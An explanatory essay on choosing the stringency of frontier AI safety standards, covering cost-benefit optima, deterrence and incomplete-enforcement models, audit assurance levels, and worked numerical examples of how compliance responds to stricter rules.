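# How strict should AI safety standards be? What cost-benefit and deterrence models can and cannot show

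## What stringency means and how an optimum is defined

An AI safety standard requires a developer to reach a stated level of safety or carry out stated safety measures. Much of the debate about such standards concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A standard's stringency is the level of safety or effort it requires. Economists have two tools for choosing it. Cost-benefit analysis weighs the harm a rule prevents against the rule's cost. Deterrence models predict whether firms will obey, given the penalty and the chance of being caught. Both tools are older than modern AI. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys a literature that began in the early 1970s and developed around car crashes, toxic waste and faulty products.

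### What a standard can require

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an early list of requirements. Before releasing a model, a developer would test it for dangerous capabilities and for whether people can control it, and outside experts would examine it too. The results would determine the terms of release, from no restrictions to no release at all, and the developer would repeat the assessment if new information emerged later. The list also had a stricter tier, for which they thought practice was still immature, including a rule against large jumps in capability from one model generation to the next.

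The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of evidence on general-purpose AI, describes many practices that a regulator could require. They include red-teaming, in which a group acts as an adversary to find weaknesses; safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use; staged release to small groups of users; and incident reporting. They also include security, especially protection of a model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model.

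The wording of a requirement matters as much as its subject. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they become outdated sooner and encourage box-ticking. The stringency of a principle is also harder to measure, because "safe and secure" could require almost nothing or almost everything depending on how it is interpreted.

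Even a precise rule can be strict or lax in several ways, including what it requires and which models it covers. Requiring developers to run a test is less strict than requiring their models to pass it. For coverage, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using more than some very large amount of computing power, and refining the definition over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now raise a model's capabilities by using more computing power when it runs instead of when it trains, so such a threshold can become less strict even if its wording stays the same.

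Then there is the amount of proof. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance that an outside audit might provide:

| Assurance level | What auditors do | What they would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test a system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
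| 2, moderate | Spend months reproducing a sample of the company's tests and checking practice against policy | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitor all models and major decisions over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may be trying to cheat | Wholly novel ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

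Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, but the fees look small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the cost of developing a leading model. If proof is expensive, the expense probably comes from other parts of the compliance cost, which is everything a firm gives up to meet a standard, including staff time and delayed releases.

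These dimensions can vary separately. A demanding safety standard that nobody checks may change behavior less than a modest one backed by serious audits, and a rule can tightly restrict one activity while leaving a more important one unrestricted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a model of three competing labs. In the baseline scenario, the labs race and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers that to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the share of computing power going into capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. These probabilities rest on assumptions about a scenario, but the mechanism is fairly general. A safety quota leaves each lab with as much reason to hurry as before. Economic models usually reduce stringency to a single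 number, which leaves out these differences.

### Why a developer left alone may choose too little safety

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. If a developer sells a system that somebody uses to make sexual images of people without their consent, the developer collects the revenue and the victims bear the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a typical case in which the cost of developing a product is less than its cost to society. A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will stop adding safeguards too early, because it ignores the harm to others that the next safeguard would prevent.

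Competition can widen the gap, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of insurance for frontier AI, adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that its benefits spill over to others, which discourages any one firm from paying for it.

Rivals may hold back even without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low enough, both race. When it is high enough, holding back is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist. Restraint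 is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so they may well race at some levels of risk where everyone else would prefer they didn't.

Customers can sometimes make firms careful without regulation. Shavell shows that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care without legal pressure, because a dangerous product has to sell at a discount. If buyers know only the industry's average risk, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and in the model care drops to zero. If the victims are not customers, the price does not reflect their losses. Much of what people fear from advanced AI, such as help with a biological attack, falls into this last category.

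Market pressure may do better with a chatbot's more ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which lose money when it misbehaves. In the model, competition generally pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may invest too little because it cannot recover in fees all the value its safety work creates for them. The model excludes catastrophic risks.

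Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make a firm take outsiders' losses into account. If a firm always paid in full, its private calculation would match society's. Shavell gives two reasons why it might not. Victims may not sue or may be unable to show who harmed them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds AI harms hard to trace to particular design choices. The firm may also be unable to pay. Take a firm with $100,000 in assets whose activity carries a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's expected loss is at most $1,000, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have. Even a very rich developer would be unable to pay in full for a catastrophe, so its incentive would also be too weak.

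Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that regulation also has a weakness, because the regulator lacks perfect information about the risk. Neither liability nor regulation is therefore always better, and Shavell concluded that it is generally best to use both. In a companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that which one to emphasize depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would face a suit, and what administration costs.

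### The planner's problem

Economists define the best level of safety as the one a planner would choose if they could order it. The planner would minimize the cost of precaution plus the expected harm that remains. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

The optimum can be shown on a graph with the amount of precaution on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis. The cost of precaution is a line rising from zero. Expected harm is a curve that starts high, falls steeply and then flattens, because the easy improvements come first. Their sum is a U-shaped curve, and the optimum is its lowest point, where the next unit of precaution costs as much as the harm it prevents. Another dollar spent on safety prevents more than a dollar of harm to the left of that point and less than a dollar to the right.

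Suppose, for example, that releasing a model untested would cause $70 million of expected harm, and that each month of testing costs $10 million.

| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $70m | $70m |
| 1 | $10m | $30m | $40m |
| 2 | $20m | $15m | $35m |
| 3 | $30m | $9m | $39m |

The planner orders two months because the third would prevent $6 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. At this optimum, $15 million of expected harm remains, and in this framework the optimal amount of risk is rarely zero.

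The total cost curve is U-shaped only if expected harm falls as standards get stricter, and some precautions don't reduce it. In Gan's model, slowing development gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. If all the danger comes from having such systems in use, and safety knowledge grows at the same pace however fast development goes, delay raises the total risk.

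The answer also depends on whose costs are counted. A full accounting would include enforcement, the benefits users lose when products arrive late, and harm to outsiders. Published models often leave some of these out, so they optimise a narrower sum than the planner's. Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes both consumers' benefits and losses outside the labs.

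### The regulator chooses a rule, and firms choose what to do

Unlike the planner, who sets the level of safety directly, a real regulator writes a rule and sets penalties, and firms then decide whether to comply. One thing they consider is the expected penalty, which is the penalty for a violation multiplied by the probability that the authorities detect and punish it. A $20 million fine with a one in ten chance of punishment is an expected penalty of $2 million, so a firm that cares only about money will still skip a month of testing if that saves $10 million. Shavell's survey gives the corresponding remedy for damages, which is that injurers who pay only a quarter of the time should pay four times the harm when they do. This works as long as they have the money. Economists call enforcement incomplete when the expected penalty is too low to make every firm comply.

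Firms can also respond by leaving the market, moving to a more lenient country, or doing little beyond the paperwork. Optimal stringency therefore has to mean the level of a standard that maximizes social benefits minus all social costs, given how firms actually respond. This can differ from the planner's level of precaution. In the testing example, suppose every developer would obey a one-month rule, but a two-month rule would lead half of them to skip testing altogether and risk the fine. The two-month rule would then cost society an average of $52.5 million per developer, with $35 million for each one that tests and $70 million for each one that doesn't. The one-month rule would cost $40 million, so it is the better rule even though two months is still the best amount of testing.

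Theorists disagree about how firms would respond even to similar safety rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level below what the market already delivers changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment in safety, though a very strict one may drive the supplier out or make businesses abandon the AI model. In a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule leaves the product less safe than no rule would. Tsoy attributes the difference to modelling choices, since Laufer and colleagues assume one supplier and one business customer, use a stylised cost function, and do not directly model competition or bargaining. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so his model leaves out the expected penalty.

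### Existing, finding and enforcing an optimum

Arguments about how strict AI rules should be often fail to separate three claims: that a model has an optimum, that we can locate it with data, and that a regulator could make firms comply with it.

An optimum is a mathematical property of a model, and it is usually easy to obtain. If the first precautions are worth their cost and later ones eventually are not, total cost is lowest at some level of precaution. Strategic behaviour complicates this a little. In the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same conditions can lead to either racing or restraint, so a regulator could not predict a rule's effect from the model without also knowing which of the two the firms were doing.

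Finding the optimum requires measuring how fast harm falls as precaution rises, what precaution costs, and how firms react. For AI, the first of these is the hardest to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Gan's model uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that figure, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, averaged over the order in which the calculation removes the contest and the shared hazard.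 Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

Whoever writes a safety standard has to estimate the right level of care in advance. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, Shavell notes that a court needs to observe only the harm. The firm, which knows its own costs, works out how careful to be instead.

Whether a rule can be enforced is a separate question from whether it is optimal. Even if a regulator knew that the best rule was a ban on training runs above a certain size, it might be unable to detect a hidden run. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the audits able to do so were not yet feasible. They guessed that the third assurance level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if large investments began soon. A duty to publish a safety document is easy to enforce, but that is no evidence that the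 duty is near optimal.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators will know little at first. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge and regulatory capacity grow. They list the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, but acknowledge that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

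## Deterrence models: when a stricter standard lowers compliance

The expected penalty limits how strict a standard firms will obey. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money some other way. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and economists later applied it to firms.

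Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of models of pollution control, states the same idea as a condition for firms. A firm with a compliance cost of c, facing a probability of punishment p and a penalty F, complies if

c ≤ p × F

Compliance costs differ between firms, and only firms whose costs are below p × F comply. Raising p or F leads more firms to comply. The increase depends on how many firms have costs between the old and new values of p × F.

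*Effectiveness of OSHA Penalties* applied this reasoning to the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, using past inspections and citations to calculate the most expensive hazard worth fixing before an inspector arrived. An owner who cared only about money would generally wait for a citation. Some owners care about other things, and Becker's equation included a term for a person's willingness to break the law. The simple condition omits that term, so it probably understates compliance among firms that would obey anyway.

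### Why rare, enormous fines are not enough

A firm that is indifferent to risk cares only about the product of p and F. Catching violators takes investigators and courts, while a fine only transfers money. Becker therefore showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by cutting p almost to zero and raising F to match. If they dislike risk, the policy deters them even more, because a rare large fine worries them more than a frequent small one with the same expected value. The policy fails if they enjoy risk, and Becker read the data on serious crime in the United States as evidence that criminals enjoy risk.

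To deter an AI developer from skipping a month of testing to save $10 million, the fine would have to be at least $1 billion if the authorities caught one violation in a hundred, and $10 billion if they caught one in a thousand. The first difficulty is that many firms couldn't pay that much. Firms can also deliberately limit how much they stand to lose. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that large American corporations moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which protected the parent company from the consequences. An AI developer could do the same with its riskiest training runs.

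Maximum fines also remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a small violation instead of a large one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and "had just as well take $5,000". If a developer faces the same ruinous fine for cutting its testing short by a week as for not testing at all, the fine gives it no reason to do any testing once it has decided to break the rule.

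Firms can also reduce the probability of detection by spending money to make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes describes factories that could add harmless "sanitized areas" so that an inspector who samples a few places is less likely to find the illegal one. In a model of this behavior, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties push firms towards operations that are harder to inspect, and pollution may rise. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect on firms, so an agency should inspect less often and more carefully than simpler models imply. At the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, an AI auditor would miss any intentional concealment, so holding such audits more often could encourage developers to hide things.

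Raising the fine for a violation can also lead firms to under-report. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models firms that decide both how much to pollute and how much to report. If the fine rises in proportion to the size of the violation, raising the rate will very likely reduce pollution but increase under-reporting. A regulator that relies on AI developers' own incident reports would face this trade-off.

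Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they fine 10% of violators $100 million and mistakenly fine 4% of compliant firms the same amount. A violator expects to lose $10 million and a compliant firm $4 million, so complying saves only $6 million in expected fines. Stigler noted that punishing the innocent encourages violations for this reason. Heyes adds that firms with low costs may do more than the rule requires to avoid a mistaken fine, which is good or bad depending on what the extra effort achieves.

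Courts and governments might also refuse to impose severe penalties. Heyes quotes Winston Harrington's remark that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair", and Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) point out that officials worry about the harm that fining a large company heavily would do to innocent employees and others, and that politicians may protect companies they regard as important. Garvie and Keeler (1994) cite an objection in principle, that smaller fines can be better when offenders dislike risk. Some firms will break the rule whatever the fine, and the risk they bear is itself a cost.

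All of this caps F. Inspections are expensive, so p has a practical cap too. A regulator deciding how strict to make a standard therefore often has to take the expected penalty as given.

### A worked example of falling compliance

According to Jones (1989), *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised in 1979 that an agency without the resources to secure full compliance should in most circumstances choose a less strict standard than it would if everyone obeyed.

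Suppose a standard requires each firm to provide an amount of safety s, which costs the firm k × s². The number k measures how expensive safety is for that firm, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across firms. The expected penalty for a violation is 0.25, however large the violation. A violator therefore provides no safety at all, because partial effort would cost money without reducing the penalty.

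A firm complies with a standard s if k × s² is at most 0.25, so k must be at most 0.25/s². At a standard of 0.5 that limit is 1, so every firm complies. At 0.75 the limit is 0.44, so 44 percent comply. At 1 it is 0.25, so 25 percent comply. Average safety is the standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

To find the best standard, suppose that a unit of safety is worth 1 to society. The net benefit is then average safety minus what firms spend on it. Fines don't count because they are transfers.

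| Standard | Firms complying | Average safety | Average compliance cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if all firms complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 0.500 |

If the regulator could make every firm comply, the best standard would be 1. With an expected penalty of 0.25, the best standard is 0.5, the strictest that every firm obeys. Doubling it to 1 halves average safety. Tightening the standard makes firms that still comply do more, but firms at the margin go from full compliance to doing nothing. Above 0.5, each 1 percent increase in the standard causes about 2 percent of the remaining compliers to stop complying, so average safety falls.

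A higher expected penalty would raise the best standard, which in this example is the square root of the expected penalty, up to a maximum of 1. The regulator would need to quadruple the expected penalty to make 1 the best standard. Doubling it would raise the best standard only to about 0.71.

The result also depends on how costs are distributed. Suppose k is 0.1 for half the firms and 0.9 for the other half. The strictest standard that all of them would obey is about 0.53, which gives a net benefit of about 0.39. At a standard of 1, the high-cost firms violate it while the low-cost firms comply, and the net benefit rises to 0.45. The regulator should therefore accept widespread violation in this case, since the firms that stop complying would have done little anyway. A regulator can't use the model without knowing how many firms are close to no longer complying, and nobody has published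 such a distribution for the few frontier developers.

Averages may be the wrong measure for AI. If one careless developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone, as in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, the safety of the least careful firm matters most. In both versions of the example, that firm provides about 0.5 under the lenient standard and nothing under the strict one, so the case for leniency is stronger than the averages suggest.

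### When the fine grows with the shortfall

Jones replied that the advice depends on how the fine varies with the shortfall. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had assumed a fixed fine, the same for a firm that just misses the standard as for one that ignores it. If the fine is instead f for each unit by which the firm falls short of the standard s, a firm that provides an amount of safety a spends k × a² on it and expects to pay p × f × (s − a) in fines. One more unit of safety costs the firm 2ka and saves it pf in expected fines. The firm adds safety until these are equal, at a = pf/(2k), or until it reaches the standard. It therefore provides the smaller of s and pf/(2k).

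If the fine is proportional to the shortfall, a stricter standard can never lower a firm's safety effort. A firm that was complying will do at least as much as before. If it was already falling short, its effort won't change, because the new standard raises the fine but not the saving from one more unit of effort. In Harford's model, a violator's actual pollution also doesn't respond to the standard when the fine is proportional to the excess. Harford observed that a pollution tax is in effect a fine for exceeding a standard of zero.

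Suppose the same industry, with k spread evenly from 0 to 1, now faces an expected fine of 0.5 per unit of shortfall. A firm that does nothing under a standard of 0.5 then expects to pay 0.25, the same as under the lump sum.

| Standard | Firms fully complying | Average safety | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

When the standard doubles, the compliance rate halves, but average safety rises by two-fifths. A regulator looking only at the compliance rate would conclude that tightening had failed. Real violators also often fall only a little short. Heyes reports a study by the White House Council on Environmental Quality in which 65 percent of industrial sources broke air pollution limits, but they were in violation 11 percent of the time and their excess emissions came to 10 percent of the standards.

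Jones went further and argued that the inspection and penalty policies under recent environmental statutes gave agencies a reason to make up for weak enforcement with stricter standards. Stricter standards can do this if the fine rises faster than a firm's shortfall from the standard. *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (Arguedas 2008) analyzes such fines. Tightening the standard increases a violator's shortfall, so each additional unit of pollution adds more to its fine, and it pollutes less. If collecting fines costs society nothing, the best policy that tolerates violations is to set the standard at zero pollution and inspect rarely. The regulator doesn't expect anyone to meet this standard and sets it only to make the fines larger.

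Many real penalties combine a fixed part with a part that depends on the violation. According to Arguedas, the portion of US water pollution penalties unrelated to the seriousness of the violation ranged from about 3 percent to almost 84 percent of the total. A fixed part brings back the sudden drop in safety. A firm with k = 1 that expects to pay 0.16 for any violation, plus 0.4 for each unit of shortfall, complies with any standard up to 0.6. Above that, it stops complying and its safety falls to 0.2, the most it would ever provide without the fixed part.

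The pessimistic example probably applies to more AI rules than Jones's reply does. A fine per unit requires somebody to measure the shortfall, which is feasible for months of testing or a percentage of computing power but much harder for "safe and secure". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nobody can yet quantify such assurances robustly. Many proposed requirements, such as publishing a document or getting an outside review, are things a developer either does or doesn't do. Some of the most powerful sanctions, such as stopping a release, are also close to lump sums. A regulator could make Jones's reply apply to more rules by designing graduated penalties.

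Jones's result also assumes that firms pay the fines they owe. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can hire lawyers to reduce its fine. A stricter standard raises the fine, which makes hiring lawyers more worthwhile, and a firm whose lawyers reduce its fine gains less from reducing its violation. In Kambhu's version, with a proportional fine, tightening the standard always makes violators do less to comply. With other assumptions, they may do more or less.

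In a simplified example of the same mechanism, testing again costs $10 million a month. The expected fine is $12 million for each missed month, and the firm can halve whatever it owes by spending $7 million on legal work. If the rule requires one month of testing, the firm tests, because testing costs $10 million, skipping it costs $12 million, and skipping it with lawyers costs $13 million. If the rule requires two months, testing for both costs $20 million and testing for one costs $22 million with the fine. Skipping both and hiring lawyers costs $19 million ($7 million plus half of $24 million), so the stricter rule cuts testing from one month to none, even though the expected fine for each missed month is larger than the cost of the test.

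In Nowell and Shogren's 1994 model of illegal dumping, which Heyes also covers, a higher fine or a higher chance of punishment might increase dumping if firms can fight enforcement. Making legal disposal cheaper always reduces dumping, as long as output stays the same. Cheaper disposal lowers c in the compliance condition, which gives firms nothing to contest. Publicly funded testing facilities might lower c for AI developers.

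### Choosing the standard and the enforcement together

So far the expected penalty has been fixed. A regulator with some control over inspections must also weigh their cost, which makes the best standard more lenient than the planner's even if every firm complies. Suppose there is one firm, with k = 0.5, and a unit of safety is still worth 1, so the planner would choose s = 1. If the law fixes the fine at 1 per unit of shortfall, the firm will obey a standard of s only if the probability of inspection is at least s. If an inspection costs 0.2, each extra unit of strictness costs society 0.2 in inspections, and the best standard is 0.8. Arguedas derives this result in general form. If the regulator can also choose the shape of the fine, the best policy in that model is a somewhat lenient standard with a proportional fine and just enough inspection to make the firm comply.

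Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, extend the idea from agencies to countries. Stricter laws need more expensive enforcement, which depends on tax revenue and honest officials, so the optimal standard is higher in richer countries. This would be a reason for a country with a small, new AI regulator to start with less demanding rules than a country with a well-staffed agency, but it is also a reason to hire more staff.

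*Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* makes the related argument that enforcers also need a reason to look for violations. Keeping enforcement costs under control requires some gap between the benefit and cost of the last unit of care. A regulator that can't change the fine can partly compensate by changing the standard. When the standard is optimal, the largest possible fine may reduce welfare.

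Some violations do no harm on balance. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* begins from the complaint that a single rule forces every firm to comply, however expensive this is. But when enforcement is incomplete, firms whose compliance costs exceed the expected penalty don't comply. If the penalty reflected the value of compliance, these would be the firms whose compliance cost more than it was worth. The worked example has no such firms, because even at a standard of 1, the firm with the highest compliance cost pays only as much as its safety is worth. In an industry that does have them, full compliance is the wrong target.

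An enforcement agency is likely to care more about the benefits of compliance than about the costs, so *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* suggests that the legislature limit the agency's budget while letting it keep part of the penalties it collects. Stigler similarly worried that agencies don't fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and that they justify their budgets by listing what they have done. The Federal Trade Commission could report that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants in its work on fur and textile labels and settled 213 cases, but it had no way to tell whether that was too much enforcement or too little.

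Viscusi (2023) proposes keeping cost-benefit analysis as the guide to regulatory standards and greatly increasing the sanctions for violations. This is consistent with the 1979 advice, which was about what to do while enforcement is weak. In the worked example, a lower standard is the best response to an expected penalty of 0.25, but the regulator would do better by raising both the penalty and the standard.

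### Newer models of weak enforcement

The models above assume that firms know p. In practice a firm has to guess it from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026) models a firm that learns about its inspector. The inspector either permanently lacks capacity and audits at a low fixed rate, or is functioning and audits more often, at a rate it can raise further with effort. Even a functioning inspector sometimes fails to complete an audit. The firm sees whether an audit took place, and each time one doesn't, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector lacks capacity.

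This can happen quickly. Suppose the firm initially sees a 20 percent chance that its inspector is constrained. A constrained inspector audits 10 percent of the time and a functioning one, at full effort, 50 percent, so the firm expects an audit with 42 percent probability. After three periods without one, the firm sees a 59 percent chance that the inspector is constrained, and the expected probability of an audit has fallen to 26 percent. If an audit catches a violation nine times out of ten, and the loss from being caught is three times the gain from a successful violation, the firm would violate in any single period once the expected probability of an audit fell below about 28 percent. Three periods without an audit are therefore enough to lead the firm to violate, and a functioning inspector at full effort would go three periods without an audit one time in eight.

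Lukyanov proves that after a long enough run of missed audits, a firm that isn't committed to obeying will violate, and a functioning inspector will work at maximum effort. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap because deterrence fails even though the inspector is doing everything it can. Further missed audits make the problem worse, while a completed audit that finds nothing can restore deterrence by showing that the inspector works. The theorem doesn't show that such a run will occur, and for a patient firm the run needed to guarantee violation may be extremely long. The model also assumes that the relationship ends when the inspector detects a violation, which gives the firm more to lose than an ordinary fine would.

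Under the original compliance condition, when firms lose confidence in the inspector, the effect is the same as a cut in the penalty. If the expected penalty in the worked example fell from 0.25 to 0.10, compliance with a standard of 0.5 would fall from 100 to 40 percent, because the standard would be too strict for the enforcement behind it. Lukyanov also compares inspectorates with the same initial average audit rate. Raising the minimum rate that a constrained inspector can manage, while lowering the maximum, keeps firms' expectations from falling as far during a run of missed audits. For a new AI regulator, this would favor a modest audit schedule it can reliably keep over an ambitious one it might not.

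Oversight can also raise the cost of complying. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) studies the pharmaceutical industry with an evolutionary model, in which strategies that pay better spread through the population of firms. Active regulators subsidize honest firms and threaten dishonest ones with fines, but they also impose red tape on honest firms at a cost of k³, where k is now an index of bureaucratic friction. More oversight encourages compliance only while the subsidy and the fine together exceed k³. Above a friction of about 0.75, compliance depends on public scrutiny, and above about 0.81 it collapses. Because the cost is cubic, the 8 percent increase in friction between those two points raises the cost of red tape by 26 percent.

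The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers deserve little weight. Polyak and Zdyrski assumed the cube and fitted eight constants to eight observations, one every two years from 2010. They also chose the weights in the indices that they fitted. The fall in their compliance index from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.60 in 2020, as the friction index passed both thresholds, fits the model but may not mean that firms complied less. The compliance index goes down when the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, sends more warning letters, so a busier regulator could lower it even if firms behaved as before.

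Admati and colleagues ask why misconduct stays profitable even when governments punish it. They cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are detected, which means that a fine would have to be at least three times the gain to deter a firm that cares only about money. Their model starts with a fine too small to deter misconduct. Shareholders, who profit from the misconduct, write the manager's pay contract, and the manager then divides effort between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it. When the government raises the fine, shareholders can rewrite the contract to restore much or all of the manager's incentive to misbehave. If the government fines the manager personally, the company can offer more shares or insurance against the fine. Some measures that look tougher, such as imposing fines at a lower threshold of misconduct, can even increase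 the harm.

A model in which F acts directly on the firm's choice leaves out this adjustment, so it may overstate what a larger fine would achieve. In Admati and colleagues' model, a significant increase in the fine still generally reduces misconduct if the contract is held fixed, and the offsetting effect depends on shareholders wanting the misconduct to continue. Where managers break rules against the owners' wishes, monitoring inside the firm matters more.

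Discounts for confessing raise a similar problem. Suppose that misconduct earns a firm $60 million, that the authorities catch it one time in three, and that the fine is $120 million. The firm expects to pay $40 million and keep $20 million. If the government now offers an 80 percent discount for reporting the violation, the firm can pay $24 million for certain and keep $36 million, which gives it a reason to commit more violations. Heyes, drawing on Kaplow and Shavell, views self-reporting more favorably because it saves the cost of detection and replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. Both arguments can be right, depending on the size of the discount. A discount that cut the fine to $40 million would leave the profit from misconduct at $20 million and still save the authorities the cost of detection.

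## Cost-benefit models of AI risk

If every firm obeyed safety standards, a regulator would not need fines or inspections and would only have to decide how much precaution is worth its cost. Economists have a simple formula for this, and several have recently adapted it to AI.

### A formula for the best precaution

Suppose that each unit of precaution costs c. Without precaution, a harm of size H happens with probability q, so the expected harm is qH. Each unit of precaution divides the remaining risk by e (about 2.718), which removes 63 percent of whatever risk is left. After s units, the total cost to society is

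cs + qH × e^(−s)

As in the testing example, the best level is where a little more precaution costs as much as the harm it prevents. Here that means c = qH × e^(−s), so

s = ln(qH/c)

If qH is below c, the best s is zero, because even the first bit of precaution costs more than it prevents. With c at $1 billion, the formula gives:

| Expected harm without precaution | Best s | Spending on precaution | Expected harm that remains | Total cost |
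|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | 0 | $0 | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| $10bn | 2.3 | $2.3bn | $1bn | $3.3bn |
| $100bn | 4.6 | $4.6bn | $1bn | $5.6bn |

Multiplying the expected harm by ten always adds 2.3 units to the best standard, so the standard rises much more slowly than the danger does. Bad estimates of the harm therefore do fairly limited damage, though underestimates do more than overestimates. If the harm is really $100 billion and the planner thinks it is $10 billion, the planner stops at 2.3 units and society bears a total cost of $12.3 billion, which is $6.7 billion more than necessary. Mistaking a harm of $10 billion for one of $100 billion wastes only $1.4 billion. A planner who is unsure about the harm should therefore lean towards strictness.

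If precaution is less effective, the best level of it, s, can rise or fall to zero. If each unit divides the risk by e^k instead of e, the best s is ln(k × qH/c)/k. With an expected harm of $10 billion, it rises from 2.3 to 3.5 as k falls from 1 to 0.2, because the planner needs more units to achieve the same reduction in risk. At a k of 0.1 it drops to zero, because even the first unit reduces expected harm by no more than it costs. Nobody has a reliable value of k for AI safety work, so a planner could know the harm exactly and still not know whether to be very strict or to do nothing.

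Under the compliance condition, a firm that faces a fixed fine and ignores harm to others meets the standard of 4.6 only if the expected penalty is at least $4.6 billion.

### Learning about harm over time

In the formula, the planner knows q and chooses once, but with a new technology, society learns about q over time and may do better to start slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

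In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. It does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors are stuck with it. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year. Each year without a disaster is good news, and the planner's estimate of the danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. Putting these values into their formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched by then:

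| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

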